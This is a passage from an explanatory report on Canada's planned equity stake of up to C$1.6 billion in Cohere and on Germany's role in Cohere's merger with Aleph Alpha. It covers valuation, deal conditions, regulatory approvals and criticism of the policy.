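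Canada may already have paid some of the money, since Cohere listed the government among its new investors that day. But an investor can sign a contract to buy shares and pay later. The C$1.6 billion is also a maximum, so Canada may pay less.

In one sense, Canadians owned a small part of Cohere before October, because the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada bought shares in September 2025. Those shares have probably almost tripled in value since then, but the bank would have to sell them to realise the gain.

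### The other investors in the Series E

Canada's money is part of the Series E, in which Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). Cohere (2026) gave the target in Canadian dollars when it announced the round's "initial close", though some reports mix currencies. Cohere calls the round the largest private financing ever for a Canadian technology company, but investors have yet to provide the full amount.

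A funding round can have several closes. Investors who are ready sign at the first, and others can join later, usually on similar terms. Cohere declined to reveal how much it had secured at the first close, though its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, said that it included "most of it", according to Dina. If he meant most of the target, investors had committed more than C$3.5 billion, but he may have been counting the payments that Canada will make only in later stages.

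| Investor | Other ties to Cohere | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Customer and funder of its compute project | Up to C$1.6 billion |
| Schwarz Group (lead investor) | Shareholder of Aleph Alpha and cloud provider | €500 million, pledged in April |
| Nvidia | Earlier investor; makes the chips for Cohere's compute project | Undisclosed |
| Bell | Customer and supplier of compute | Undisclosed |
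| Inovia Capital | Earlier investor | Undisclosed |
| Prosperity7 Ventures, part of Saudi Aramco's venture business | Earlier investor | Undisclosed |
| Bullhound Capital | None known | Undisclosed |

Canada would provide almost a quarter of the C$7 billion and nearly twice as much as Schwarz Group, although Schwarz leads the round. Private investors would provide most of the rest.

Some of the investors will get part of their money back as revenue, because Cohere will spend a large part of the Series E on computing power. Bell sells it computing power directly, and the machines Cohere buys or rents often contain Nvidia's chips. These investors can make money even if Cohere's shares perform badly. Canada has no comparable business with Cohere, though it will collect taxes from the company's new employees.

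In September the Globe and Mail reported that Cohere was in talks to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers. A month later the target was US$5 billion, perhaps because demand for the shares was strong or because Cohere had decided it needed more money to compete.

At the announcement, Aidan Gomez said that Canada now had "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". By valuation, that depends on how much the round raises. The French developer Mistral was worth €21 billion (about US$24 billion) in September. Cohere would be slightly ahead at US$25.5 billion with the full Series E, but was behind at US$20.5 billion without the new money.

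### How much of Cohere Canada would own

Canada would own about 4.5% of Cohere if it invested its maximum of C$1.6 billion, or about US$1.14 billion, in a full US$5 billion round. This estimate is Canada's investment divided by Cohere's value after the round, US$25.5 billion, which is the US$20.5 billion value before the round plus the new money.

The September report had put Cohere's value at US$20 billion. If that had included the new money, the same investment would have bought 5.7%, but the October figures make the lower estimate much more likely. The share could still change for other reasons:

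| Case | Value of Cohere after the round | Canada's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere raises the full US$5 billion | US$25.5 billion | 4.5% |
| Cohere raises only US$3 billion | US$23.5 billion | 4.9% |
| Canada pays only half its maximum, others pay in full | US$24.9 billion | 2.3% |
| Cohere raises the full sum, then issues new shares worth 10% of the company to Aleph Alpha's owners | US$28.3 billion | 4.0% |

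The last case matters only if the US$20.5 billion excludes Aleph Alpha. The Financial Times's valuation of about US$20 billion in April was for the two companies together, so investors may have included Aleph Alpha in October too. In that case the merger would not reduce Canada's share. The estimates also assume that Canada pays the same price per share in every stage. If later payments were at the market price, Canada would get fewer shares for its money as Cohere grew.

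### Whether the purchase depends on the merger

None of the five conditions mentions Aleph Alpha. The timing also suggests that the merger and the share purchase are independent, because Cohere completed the first close of the Series E while it was still in what McLauchlan called the "final steps" of acquiring the German company. Canada's contract could make later payments conditional on the merger, but the government has not announced such a condition.

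The C$1.6 billion is therefore support for Cohere, which would presumably keep the money if regulators blocked the merger. It may still help the merger, because combining two companies costs money and German customers may be more willing to rely on a supplier with several billion dollars of new funding.

The conditions will apply to the merged company as long as Cohere remains its parent. Cohere can open a second headquarters in Berlin, but it must remain incorporated in Canada. This requirement makes it clearer which country's law will govern the board.

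### A policy of taking stakes

The government had already planned in its June AI strategy to take equity stakes in Canada's most promising AI firms to speed up the creation of "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). The strategy's C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is to buy shares in small and medium-sized companies. Canada's commitment to Cohere is more than three times the size of that fund, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

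In spring 2026 the government also announced a separate C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that is to buy stakes in Canadian companies and projects alongside private investors. The most Canada could pay for Cohere's shares equals about 6% of that fund.

Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne defended the policy at an event in Ottawa on 2 November, three days before the date set for Budget 2026. He called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). He expected the state to become more involved in strategic industries. Evan Solomon told BetaKit after the announcement that the government would take further stakes.

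In an interview after the budget, Solomon linked the policy to the problem of companies leaving Canada and said it was his job to give them reasons to stay. Soltys (2026) writes in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* that some of the budget's measures serve the same purpose. The government wants to avoid more cases like Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies that started in Toronto and that Soltys cites as examples of firms being acquired or moving south.

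Equity suits this purpose better than a contribution in one respect, because Canada, as a shareholder, would receive part of the price if an American competitor bought a company that the government had helped to grow. Canada would still lose the company, so the policy is a more reliable way to compensate the government for such a sale than to prevent it.

### Picking winners

Some policy experts object that the government should not choose which companies succeed. Officials usually know less about a market than professional investors do, and they may favour companies that are well connected or politically attractive. A subsidised company can then outbid rivals for engineers even if its products are worse.

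Champagne replied that "scale matters" in strategic industries, that other countries have supported their own AI champions, and that Canada had done this before. In 2009, for instance, it took shares in General Motors, the last of which it sold in 2015. But that investment was part of a rescue, whereas Cohere was growing quickly when the government invested.

A better defence is that private investors in the Series E are risking billions of dollars at the same valuation, so the government did not choose Cohere on its own judgement alone. But several of them have other reasons to support the company. Schwarz Group wants the merger to succeed, and Nvidia and Bell can earn money from Cohere's spending. Bullhound Capital's investment supports the defence better, because the firm is new to Cohere and has no known business with it.

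Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of Research in Motion, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic government investment, which suggests that he objects more to this purchase than to state investment in general. Research in Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone and was once Canada's most celebrated technology company, also illustrates the risk. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value between 2008 and 2012 as customers moved to rival phones, so a government that had bought in at the peak to support a national champion would have lost almost all its money.

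The opposition Conservatives asked why Cohere needed public money at all (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). If private investors would have bought the shares anyway, Canada's money added little to Cohere's growth, but if they would not have bought them at this price, the investment was less commercial than the government claims.

The government's best answer is probably that its money secured conditions on jobs, compute and location that private investors would not have asked for. Carney also argued that it is in everyone's interest for Cohere to grow "bigger and faster". That could justify public money even in a round that private investors would have filled, if Cohere can do much more with C$7 billion than with C$5.4 billion. Neither Carney nor Cohere has explained what difference the extra money would make.

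### One large bet

Scott notes that the purchase is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. It is almost as much as the government had recently promised to the whole Canadian venture capital industry, and about half of what all Canadian AI companies raised in venture capital in 2025.

Venture capital funds usually spread their money over dozens of companies because most startups fail or return little, and a few large successes cover the losses. With C$1.6 billion, the government could have invested C$50 million in each of 32 companies. If it invests only in Cohere, the result depends on one management team and one kind of product.

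The price adds to the risk. Cohere's annual recurring revenue was perhaps US$400 million in the autumn, a rough estimate based on its published growth rates. Investors valued the company at about 50 times that amount before the new investment. The price would look reasonable if recurring revenue kept growing by 165% a year, which would bring it to about US$2.8 billion in two years. But fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get larger, and Cohere competes with American companies that have far more money for compute.

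The reply, based on Champagne's argument about scale, is that spreading the money would defeat its purpose. A company that sells business software can do a lot with C$50 million, but one that trains large models can spend that on computing power alone. If Canada wants a domestic developer of such models, it has to make large investments in very few companies, and Cohere is the only Canadian candidate in the government's strategy.

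This answers the objection only for people who accept the goal. Someone who thinks Canada would gain more from using AI well than from building its own models would still prefer to spend the money on the 32 smaller companies, or on training for businesses that have not yet found a use for AI. The government can reduce the concentration over time through the two investment funds, and because the investment is made in stages, it can stop before paying the whole sum.

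### The cost per job

Dividing C$1.6 billion by 1,000 jobs gives C$1.6 million per job. The arithmetic is correct, but the result would be a cost only if the government gave the money away. Canada is buying shares that it may be able to sell, so the cost of the jobs depends on the price it eventually gets:

| If Canada pays C$1.6 billion and sells its shares for | Loss or gain before interest | Loss per job, for 1,000 jobs |
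|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C$1.6 billion loss | C$1.6 million |
| C$1.2 billion | C$400 million loss | C$400,000 |
| C$1.6 billion | None | None |
| C$2.4 billion | C$800 million gain | None |

If the government borrowed the full C$1.6 billion at 3%, interest would add C$48 million a year to the cost. Over four years, that would be about C$190,000 per job. Paying in stages would reduce the interest, because Canada would borrow some of the money later.

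The simple calculation can also understate the cost of each job, because Cohere would have hired some engineers in Canada without the government's money. If Canada sold its shares at a loss of C$400 million and 800 of the 1,000 jobs would have existed anyway, the investment would have created only 200 jobs, at C$2 million each before interest.

Jobs are only one reason for the purchase. Carney said that all Canadians would have a share in Cohere's success. The full C$1.6 billion is a little under C$40 per person in Canada. Even if the shares doubled in value, the gain would be about that much per person before interest, and it would go into the federal budget. Most Canadians would probably benefit more from a successful Cohere's products and tax revenue than from the profit on its shares.

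### Undisclosed terms

Venture capitalists who spoke to Scott wanted to know which milestones Cohere has to reach and what means of control the government has. The Conservatives called for the release of the terms on 2 November. Several of the missing details could greatly change the value of the deal:

- **The class of shares.** Venture investors often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and employees if the company is sold cheaply. With ordinary shares, Canada would have less protection against a loss.
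- **Control rights.** Investors can negotiate a seat on the board, access to internal accounts or a veto over certain decisions. Without such rights, Canada would have to rely on Cohere's own reports about jobs and spending.
- **Penalties.** The contract could let Canada stop paying, demand compensation or sell its shares back to Cohere if the company breaks a promise. It could also leave the government with no remedy except publicity.

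The government has responded that paying in stages and receiving regular reports will hold Cohere accountable. It has not said whether the public will see the reports. Soltys asked Solomon in the November interview how much Canadians could expect to know about the government's growing technology shareholdings.

Private companies have legitimate reasons to keep some terms secret. The milestones could show competitors what Cohere plans to build, and future investors could use Canada's terms in their own negotiations. These reasons are much weaker for the control rights and penalties. The government could reveal whether it has a board seat, or what happens if Cohere leaves the country, without telling competitors anything about Cohere's products.

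Secrecy also makes it difficult to judge the investment later. Cohere does not publish full accounts, and its shares have no daily market price. If it went public, securities law would require it to disclose much more about its finances and important contracts. Until then, members of parliament must rely mainly on what the government and Cohere choose to tell them.

### Owner, funder, customer and regulator

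Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group founded by technology entrepreneurs, objected that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". Ottawa has all four roles with Cohere. It is buying shares in the company, contributing up to C$240 million to its compute project, using its models in federal departments and making the privacy and AI laws it has to follow.

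The government should want low prices and the freedom to change supplier as a customer of Cohere, but as an owner it gains if Cohere charges more and keeps its customers. Federal departments' known civilian contracts with Cohere are still far too small to affect the value of a C$1.6 billion stake. But when the government announced its second memorandum with Cohere in August 2025, procurement minister Joël Lightbound wanted the government to be "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions", according to the Government of Canada. If federal purchases grew to hundreds of millions of dollars, they could noticeably raise the value of Canada's shares.

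That would also make Cohere's success harder to interpret. Other investors might see large government contracts as proof that its products are good, when officials had chosen the products partly to support the company. Competing suppliers could reasonably doubt that they had a fair chance, especially since the departments awarded the known civilian contracts without competition.

The conflict between owner and regulator is more difficult because it could affect people who never use Cohere. Suppose the new digital regulator found that business chatbots were leaking personal information and wanted to order developers to withdraw them until they fixed the leaks. The order would protect the public but could reduce the value of Canada's shares just before a planned sale. Even if the regulator ignored the shares, it would have to convince the public that it had.

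The government's roles also overlap, to a lesser extent, at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which researches the risks of AI models. The innovation department leads the institute and is also a Cohere customer. Cohere has promised to keep working with the institute, which gives researchers useful access to a developer, but the institute could come to depend on that access and become reluctant to criticise the company.

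The government has not published a detailed plan for keeping the four roles separate, although Soltys put Hargreaves's question to Solomon directly. The government could transfer the shares to a separate public corporation with its own board, as it did with its General Motors shares, and keep the regulator independent of ministers. It could also require open competitions for contracts above a certain size. Patrick Pichette's promise to leave decisions about Cohere to a colleague has the same purpose, but it covers only one official at one agency.

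None of these measures would remove the conflict entirely, because the cabinet ultimately controls both the shares and most proposals for new laws. Governments that own shares in banks, airlines or energy companies face the same conflict, but they usually have more experience regulating those industries, while Canada is still writing its main rules for AI.

### What the headquarters condition can enforce

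The condition that Cohere keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters seems the firmest of the five, but the headquarters requirement is looser than the incorporation one. Where a company is incorporated is clear-cut, and moving its incorporation abroad is a formal legal step. But Cohere could keep an official head office in Toronto while its chief executive and most of its researchers worked in San Francisco.

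Canada's shares alone would not let it stop the company from moving its incorporation to another country. Under both federal and Ontario company law, shareholders must approve such a move by two-thirds of the votes cast, so Canada, with 4.5%, could block it only if many others voted against it too. The stake is also slightly too small to demand a shareholders' meeting, which usually takes 5% of the voting shares. The condition therefore depends on the contract or on special rights attached to Canada's shares.

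Until the last payment, the government can withhold money if Cohere breaks its conditions. This is a strong incentive to comply if hundreds of millions of dollars remain, but it disappears once Canada has paid in full. Canada would then need another remedy, such as a penalty or a right to make Cohere buy back the shares. The published conditions on jobs and compute run until 2030, but the headquarters condition has no published end date. It could be permanent, or it could expire with the others or when Canada sells its stake.

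A foreign takeover is a more likely threat than a voluntary move. As published, the condition does not require Canadian ownership. An American company could buy Cohere, leave it incorporated in Canada with an office in Toronto, and still make the important decisions in the United States. US authorities could then use the CLOUD Act to demand data that the new owner controlled through Cohere. The Canadian headquarters would be much less valuable to customers who chose Cohere to avoid American law.

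Canada can reject a foreign takeover under the Investment Canada Act whether or not it owns shares. The stake might complicate a review under the act, since the government could make a large profit by approving the sale. If an American buyer offered twice the price that Canada had paid, approval could earn the government up to C$1.6 billion, while rejection would keep Canada's only large model developer under Canadian control.

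## Germany's part: contracts, merger approval and private capital

The German government has put far less money behind Cohere than Canada has. By early December 2026, it had decided to buy a one-euro stake and was considering a larger one. It also reportedly planned to become a customer of the merged company, but no contract seems to have followed. The largest German sum in the deal, €500 million, comes from the privately owned Schwarz Group. The merger had apparently not closed, and the most important approval is probably the German economy ministry's security review.

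### What Aleph Alpha has sold to public authorities

Aleph Alpha's main product for officials is an AI assistant. Officials can use it to chat with ready-made or custom AI agents, according to Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the Public Sector*. They can also research a subject, summarise texts and ask questions about documents, according to *The AI assistant for public administration* by STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud service. STACKIT estimates that 40–60% of work in public administration is repetitive, such as filling out forms and drafting letters. This is a seller's estimate, and officials would still have to check much of the assistant's output.

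Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state, was an early customer. In 2023 its officials began testing F13, an AI assistant that the company developed with the state. The project lasted but did not secure the company a permanent customer. In 2025 the state released F13's code as open source, so other authorities can adapt it without buying it from Aleph Alpha.

The best-documented federal customer is the Federal Employment Agency, which pays unemployment benefits and helps people find work. In October 2024 it signed a €19 million framework agreement with Aleph Alpha, as Nemitz (2024) reported in *The Federal Employment Agency concludes framework agreement with Alep Alpha*. A framework agreement sets the terms for future orders, often up to a maximum, so the agency may spend less than the full amount, but that amount is about eleven times the value of the Canadian government's three known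 civilian contracts with Cohere.

EU rules normally limit such agreements to four years. Spread evenly over that period, €19 million would be about €4.8 million a year, or 11% of Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue. The company's revenue rose from less than €1 million in 2023, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), to €31 million in 2024. The agreement came too late to explain much of that increase. Some of it may have come from Aleph Alpha's shareholders, whose funding package of late 2023 included business and licensing commitments.

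STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud provider, lists the assistant as unavailable in *GovTech AI Assistant for public administration* and promises a "more powerful and future-proof solution". The replacement might combine Aleph Alpha's assistant with Cohere's North, since the two products overlap, but STACKIT does not explain the change.

The German state has supported Aleph Alpha mainly as a customer, and grants have played almost no part in the company's finances. Aleph Alpha declared no public grants above €10,000 for 2023, according to the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2025), and made the same declaration for 2025.

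The merger should not interrupt existing contracts. If Aleph Alpha continues as a subsidiary of Cohere, the Federal Employment Agency will still have a contract with the same legal entity. But some public contracts let the customer withdraw when a supplier changes owners, and an agency that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German might want to do so.

### Berlin as customer and shareholder

The German government's reported promise to buy from the merged company is vague. Press reports in April used the terms "key customer" and "anchor customer" but gave no amount, product or date. In the same coverage, heise online reported that Wildberger called for "strong players" that combine research, products and sovereign infrastructure, which explains why he likes the merger but does not commit his ministry to an order.

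His ministry does spend heavily on sovereign AI. In May 2026 it awarded a contract worth up to €250 million for a federal AI cloud, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*. The merger had been announced a month earlier, but the merged company did not yet exist, so this contract cannot be the promised order. Ministries could still use such a cloud to run models like Cohere's.

GovTech Platforms, a company linked to the association GovTech Deutschland, has a separate cloud framework contract that is also worth up to €250 million, which has caused some confusion. Cornelißen found that the two contracts had different buyers and winners, although some firms are involved in both. The digital ministry joined the association in January 2026, and one of the ministry's state secretaries, Markus Richter, chairs the association's governing board. Municipal IT providers accuse the association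 of building its own platforms outside the official bodies. A company selling AI to German authorities has to deal with several competing buyers, so the digital ministry's support alone will not win it the whole market.

European law also limits what the ministry can promise. Federal ministries generally have to open contracts above €140,000 to bidders from across the EU. Ministries can require that data stay in Europe or that foreign authorities have no access to it, which would suit Cohere. But Mistral and other European suppliers could meet the same requirements. A ministry could buy directly from Cohere only under an exception, for example if no other company could supply what it needed.

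Canada's support could complicate Cohere's bids for the largest public contracts. Under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a company bidding for a public contract worth at least €250 million must report financial contributions of €4 million or more from any non-EU country over the previous three years. Cohere would have to report Canada's contribution to its compute project and Canada's purchase of Cohere shares. The European Commission could block the award if it found that foreign subsidies had let Cohere make an unfairly good offer. Canada has called its share purchase a commercial investment, which would help Cohere's case.

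Germany may also put more money into the company itself. A ministry spokesperson said in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* that the government is examining a larger holding than its one-euro stake, and *1-Euro-Beteiligung* describes the possible stake as significantly larger. Neither source gives an amount. At the Series E valuation, €100 million would buy about 0.4% of Cohere, and matching Canada's C$1.6 billion would cost about €1 billion.

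In 2021 the German government bought influence over the defence electronics company Hensoldt. The state-owned development bank KfW paid about €464 million for 25.1% of the shares, enough to block important shareholder decisions under German law. A quarter of Cohere would cost more than US$6 billion, so Germany is likely to depend on special rights for its influence even if it buys more shares. A larger stake would mainly give it a share of the profits and losses.

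### Schwarz Group's cloud and data centre

Schwarz Group belongs almost entirely to a charitable foundation, and its €500 million pledge commits no taxpayers' money. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported in October that the group was making a large investment in Cohere, but the size of its eventual stake is unclear. The news agency dpa-AFX changed a headline about the investment because the investors' exact shares were not public, as it explained in *KORREKTUR* (2026).

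If the whole pledge went into shares at the October valuation, it would buy a little over 2% of Cohere. Schwarz also owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, according to Delfineo (2026), a news digest, so it would receive about a fifth or more of the 10% going to that company's shareholders. Together, these shares would give Schwarz perhaps 4% of Cohere or somewhat more, close to Canada's maximum stake.

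Schwarz's influence probably comes more from its role as a supplier. The merged company is to offer a sovereign product on STACKIT, according to Channel Post MEA's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions*. A ministry would rent space on STACKIT's machines to run Cohere's models, and its files would stay in data centres that a German company operates. Cohere would supply the software and updates.

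This arrangement avoids the weakness of CoreWeave's site in Ontario, where an American company runs the machines, but some American influence remains. The chips would probably come from Nvidia. Lidl also runs supermarkets in the United States, so an American court might have some power over the wider group. STACKIT could argue that a separate company runs those supermarkets and has no access to STACKIT's customer data.

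Schwarz is also building an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, designed for up to 100,000 AI chips. It should have about 200 megawatts of power at first, almost a quarter of the Canadian-controlled compute capacity that Ottawa was negotiating in June. The first phase is due to finish at the end of 2027, so the merged company will need STACKIT's existing sites or other suppliers until then.

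The merger probably gives Schwarz's data centre project a large customer. But if Cohere sells less than expected, Schwarz could lose money on both the data centre and its shares in Cohere.

Schwarz appears to be paying for Lübbenau with its own money. Public money could still reach its data centres through Germany's plans for an AI "gigafactory", the EU's term for a very large computing site financed jointly by public and private investors. In August 2026 the German government raised its funding for one from about €800 million to €1 billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). If Schwarz took part in a winning bid, the state would be helping to finance one of Cohere's main suppliers. The money would support computing infrastructure that Cohere's competitors might also be able to use.

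### Which approvals the merger needs

The companies have not published a list of the authorities that must approve the merger. The table shows which reviews could apply, based on the legal thresholds and the companies' published revenue.

| Review | Who decides | Test | Does it apply? | Publicly known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German foreign investment screening | Economy ministry | Likely harm to public order or security | Very probably | None |
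| German merger control | Federal Cartel Office | Significant harm to competition | Probably not, unless Schwarz's role brings it in | None |
| EU merger control | European Commission | Significant harm to competition | Almost certainly not | None |
| Canadian foreign investment review | Industry minister and cabinet | Net benefit to Canada, or harm to national security | Possibly, for foreign investors' stakes in Cohere | None |

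#### Foreign investment screening

Germany's economy ministry can review any deal in which a non-EU buyer acquires at least 25% of a German company, so it can review Cohere's takeover of all of Aleph Alpha. For sensitive technologies the threshold is 10% or 20%, and the buyer has to notify the ministry and wait for clearance before closing.

The sensitive technologies include some kinds of AI, such as systems that someone could use for automated cyberattacks, surveillance or imitating people to spread disinformation. A general language model can imitate people quite well, so Aleph Alpha's models might fall into this category. The ministry also has reason to look closely because Aleph Alpha works for public authorities, and the acquisition could give a foreign company access to details of how a German agency handles confidential files.

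The ministry has two months after learning of a signed contract to open an in-depth review, which can then take another four months or longer. If it learned of the merger on 16 September, the deadline to open a review would be mid-November. An in-depth review could continue well into 2027. The ministry rarely publishes individual decisions, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it has not cleared the deal.

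A prohibition seems very unlikely. It would need the consent of the federal government, whose digital minister has publicly welcomed the merger and whose finance ministry has approved a stake in the buyer. Canada is also a NATO ally with which Germany is negotiating a strategic partnership.

The economy ministry seems more likely to impose conditions on a takeover than to block it. It can require safeguards or sign a contract with the buyer, for instance to keep important technology available in Germany. The guarantees that the digital ministry described in November might partly serve this purpose, but the promises on jobs and investment go beyond security and look more like industrial policy.

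#### Competition law

The Federal Cartel Office can normally review a merger only if the companies' combined worldwide revenue exceeded €500 million in the last financial year. Even if Cohere had earned its full US$240 million of recurring revenue in 2025, the two companies' combined revenue would have been only about €250 million. The EU's thresholds are in the billions of euros.

Schwarz could change the result because its annual revenue is well over €100 billion. That revenue would count if Schwarz gained joint control of the merged company, or enough influence to affect how that company competes. An estimated stake of about 4% would not normally be enough, but a board seat, special voting rights and a major supply contract could together strengthen the case that Schwarz had such control or influence.

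A review would probably not stop the deal. Cohere and Aleph Alpha are small next to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the merger could give customers a stronger alternative to them. The companies would look larger only if the office defined the market very narrowly, for example as sovereign AI for German authorities. Even then, customers could turn to Mistral or open-source models.

#### Canadian review and closing

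Canada mainly reviews foreign purchases of Canadian companies, but here the Canadian company is the buyer. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would own only about a tenth of Cohere, far too little to control it. The Canadian government can still review smaller foreign investments on national security grounds, and it usually looks more closely at investors owned by a foreign state. Germany's one-euro stake could draw that closer review if it came with a veto over Cohere's decisions in Toronto.

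By early December, there was no public sign that the merger had closed. On 26 November *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* still described it as something the companies had agreed on. A Canadian government news release from early November mentions Cohere's growth "following its merger", but this more likely refers to the agreement or the expected closing than to a completed deal. In September the deal was expected to close by the end of the year, which was still possible if the companies already had the approvals they needed.

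### Solomon in Berlin, November 2026

Solomon came to Berlin for Germany's Digital Summit on 2 and 3 November, days after Carney committed Canada to buying Cohere's shares. He gave a speech on cooperation between technological middle powers and joined a discussion that Merz hosted. He also met Wildberger and ministers from France and the Netherlands.

The visit produced no new funding terms, deadlines or specific next steps, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon's Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026). In the article's account of the funding for LawZero, Canada is to pay C$150 million and Germany €100 million. Germany's payment still depended on a notification involving the European Commission, probably under the EU's rules on state aid.

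This meeting was more closely connected to the merger than earlier ones. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Solomon and Wildberger discussed building on "recent announcements made by the two countries" to invest in LawZero and support Cohere's growth after the merger. The department's summary presents support for Cohere as a shared policy of both governments, which their agreements up to August had not done.

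It does not explain what Germany's support consisted of. Canada had just announced up to C$1.6 billion, but Germany's one-euro stake did not become public until three weeks later. The ministers may have discussed the stake privately, or the department may have meant the promises of support made in April.

Solomon also met representatives of Schwarz Digits, the software company SAP and the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient. They discussed AI adoption and digital innovation in Canada, so the German companies may also have been looking for Canadian customers. Wildberger described the two countries' approach as "sovereignty through partnership". For Germany, that means accepting a Canadian owner for Aleph Alpha as long as the partnership reduces Germany's dependence on the United States.

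### Canadian access to JUPITER

On 30 October, the day after the Cohere announcement, Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing programme. Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich in western Germany, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The network includes 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which help companies and researchers develop AI.

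The agreement is between Canada and the EU and has no evident link to the merger. It is part of a package called the "Alliance for the Future", which also covers energy, defence, student exchanges and a possible transatlantic data cable. Germany benefits as an EU member and as JUPITER's host.

The merged company would gain little from it. As a German company, Aleph Alpha could already apply for European computing time, so Cohere could have used the same machines through its Heidelberg researchers. The programme also awards time for particular projects. A researcher might use it to train or test an experimental model, but Cohere could not rely on it to serve thousands of customers every day.

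Smaller Canadian companies and universities have more to gain, since many cannot afford a large block of compute. Solomon said it gave them "a compute power no one can build alone". Canada's own public supercomputer is also behind schedule. The government had expected to choose an operator in the autumn, but Solomon has now promised a decision early in 2027. He told BetaKit that the new machine could later join the European network.

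Even together, Canada and Europe remain far behind the United States in compute, as Loupia (2026) argues in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. The JUPITER supercomputer cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. Schwarz plans to spend about €11 billion in Lübbenau, 22 times as much as JUPITER cost.

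### What German critics say

The main German objection is that the country is losing an independent AI developer. hightechinvesting wrote that the merger looked more like an emergency sale. Heise concluded that the Canadians would "clearly have the say".

Control is moving to Canada, but "emergency sale" is an exaggeration. Aleph Alpha was not about to run out of cash. Investors had valued it at roughly €500 million in 2023, according to Delfineo, while its shareholders' 10% stake in the merged company was worth about US$2 billion at the April valuation. Owners who are forced to sell rarely get more than three times the earlier price. However, Aleph Alpha's shareholders are receiving shares in a private company, so they will make that profit only if Cohere keeps its value.

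Supporters can also reply that Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large language models, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* points out. If it had stayed independent, Germany would have kept a software company with a research team, but not a rival to OpenAI.

The research team is still productive. In October 2026 Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, under the slogan "sovereign AI made in Germany", according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Digits wants the merged company to build such specialised models, for example to analyse the processes of German engineering firms. Germany has an advantage there because its manufacturers have technical data and expertise that American AI companies lack. But after the merger, Cohere's management will decide whether the Heidelberg team gets the money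 and computing power to build Kolibri's successors.

The merger may also not create a strong enough company. When Wildberger spoke of leading AI companies joining forces, heise online called that description debatable and noted that Cohere had a much smaller market position than OpenAI or Anthropic. Cohere's new funding partly addresses this concern by giving the company far more money than Aleph Alpha ever had, though still much less than the American leaders can spend.

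Germany could have tried to keep Aleph Alpha independent by funding it. The company lost €34.1 million in 2025, so the €1 billion the government has set aside for a gigafactory would have covered losses of that size for 29 years. But this would only have sustained the company at its existing size, and building competitive general models would have cost far more. The government would also have needed the Commission's approval for most forms of state aid, and a way to attract customers who had not bought enough before.

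A less expensive option is for the state to own the applications and treat the language model as a replaceable part. Baden-Württemberg moved in this direction when it published F13's code. An authority that can switch models is less vulnerable if Cohere raises its prices or neglects its German business, whatever the nationality of Cohere's owners. But the authority needs its own engineers to maintain the software and test each new model, and many German authorities would struggle to hire them.
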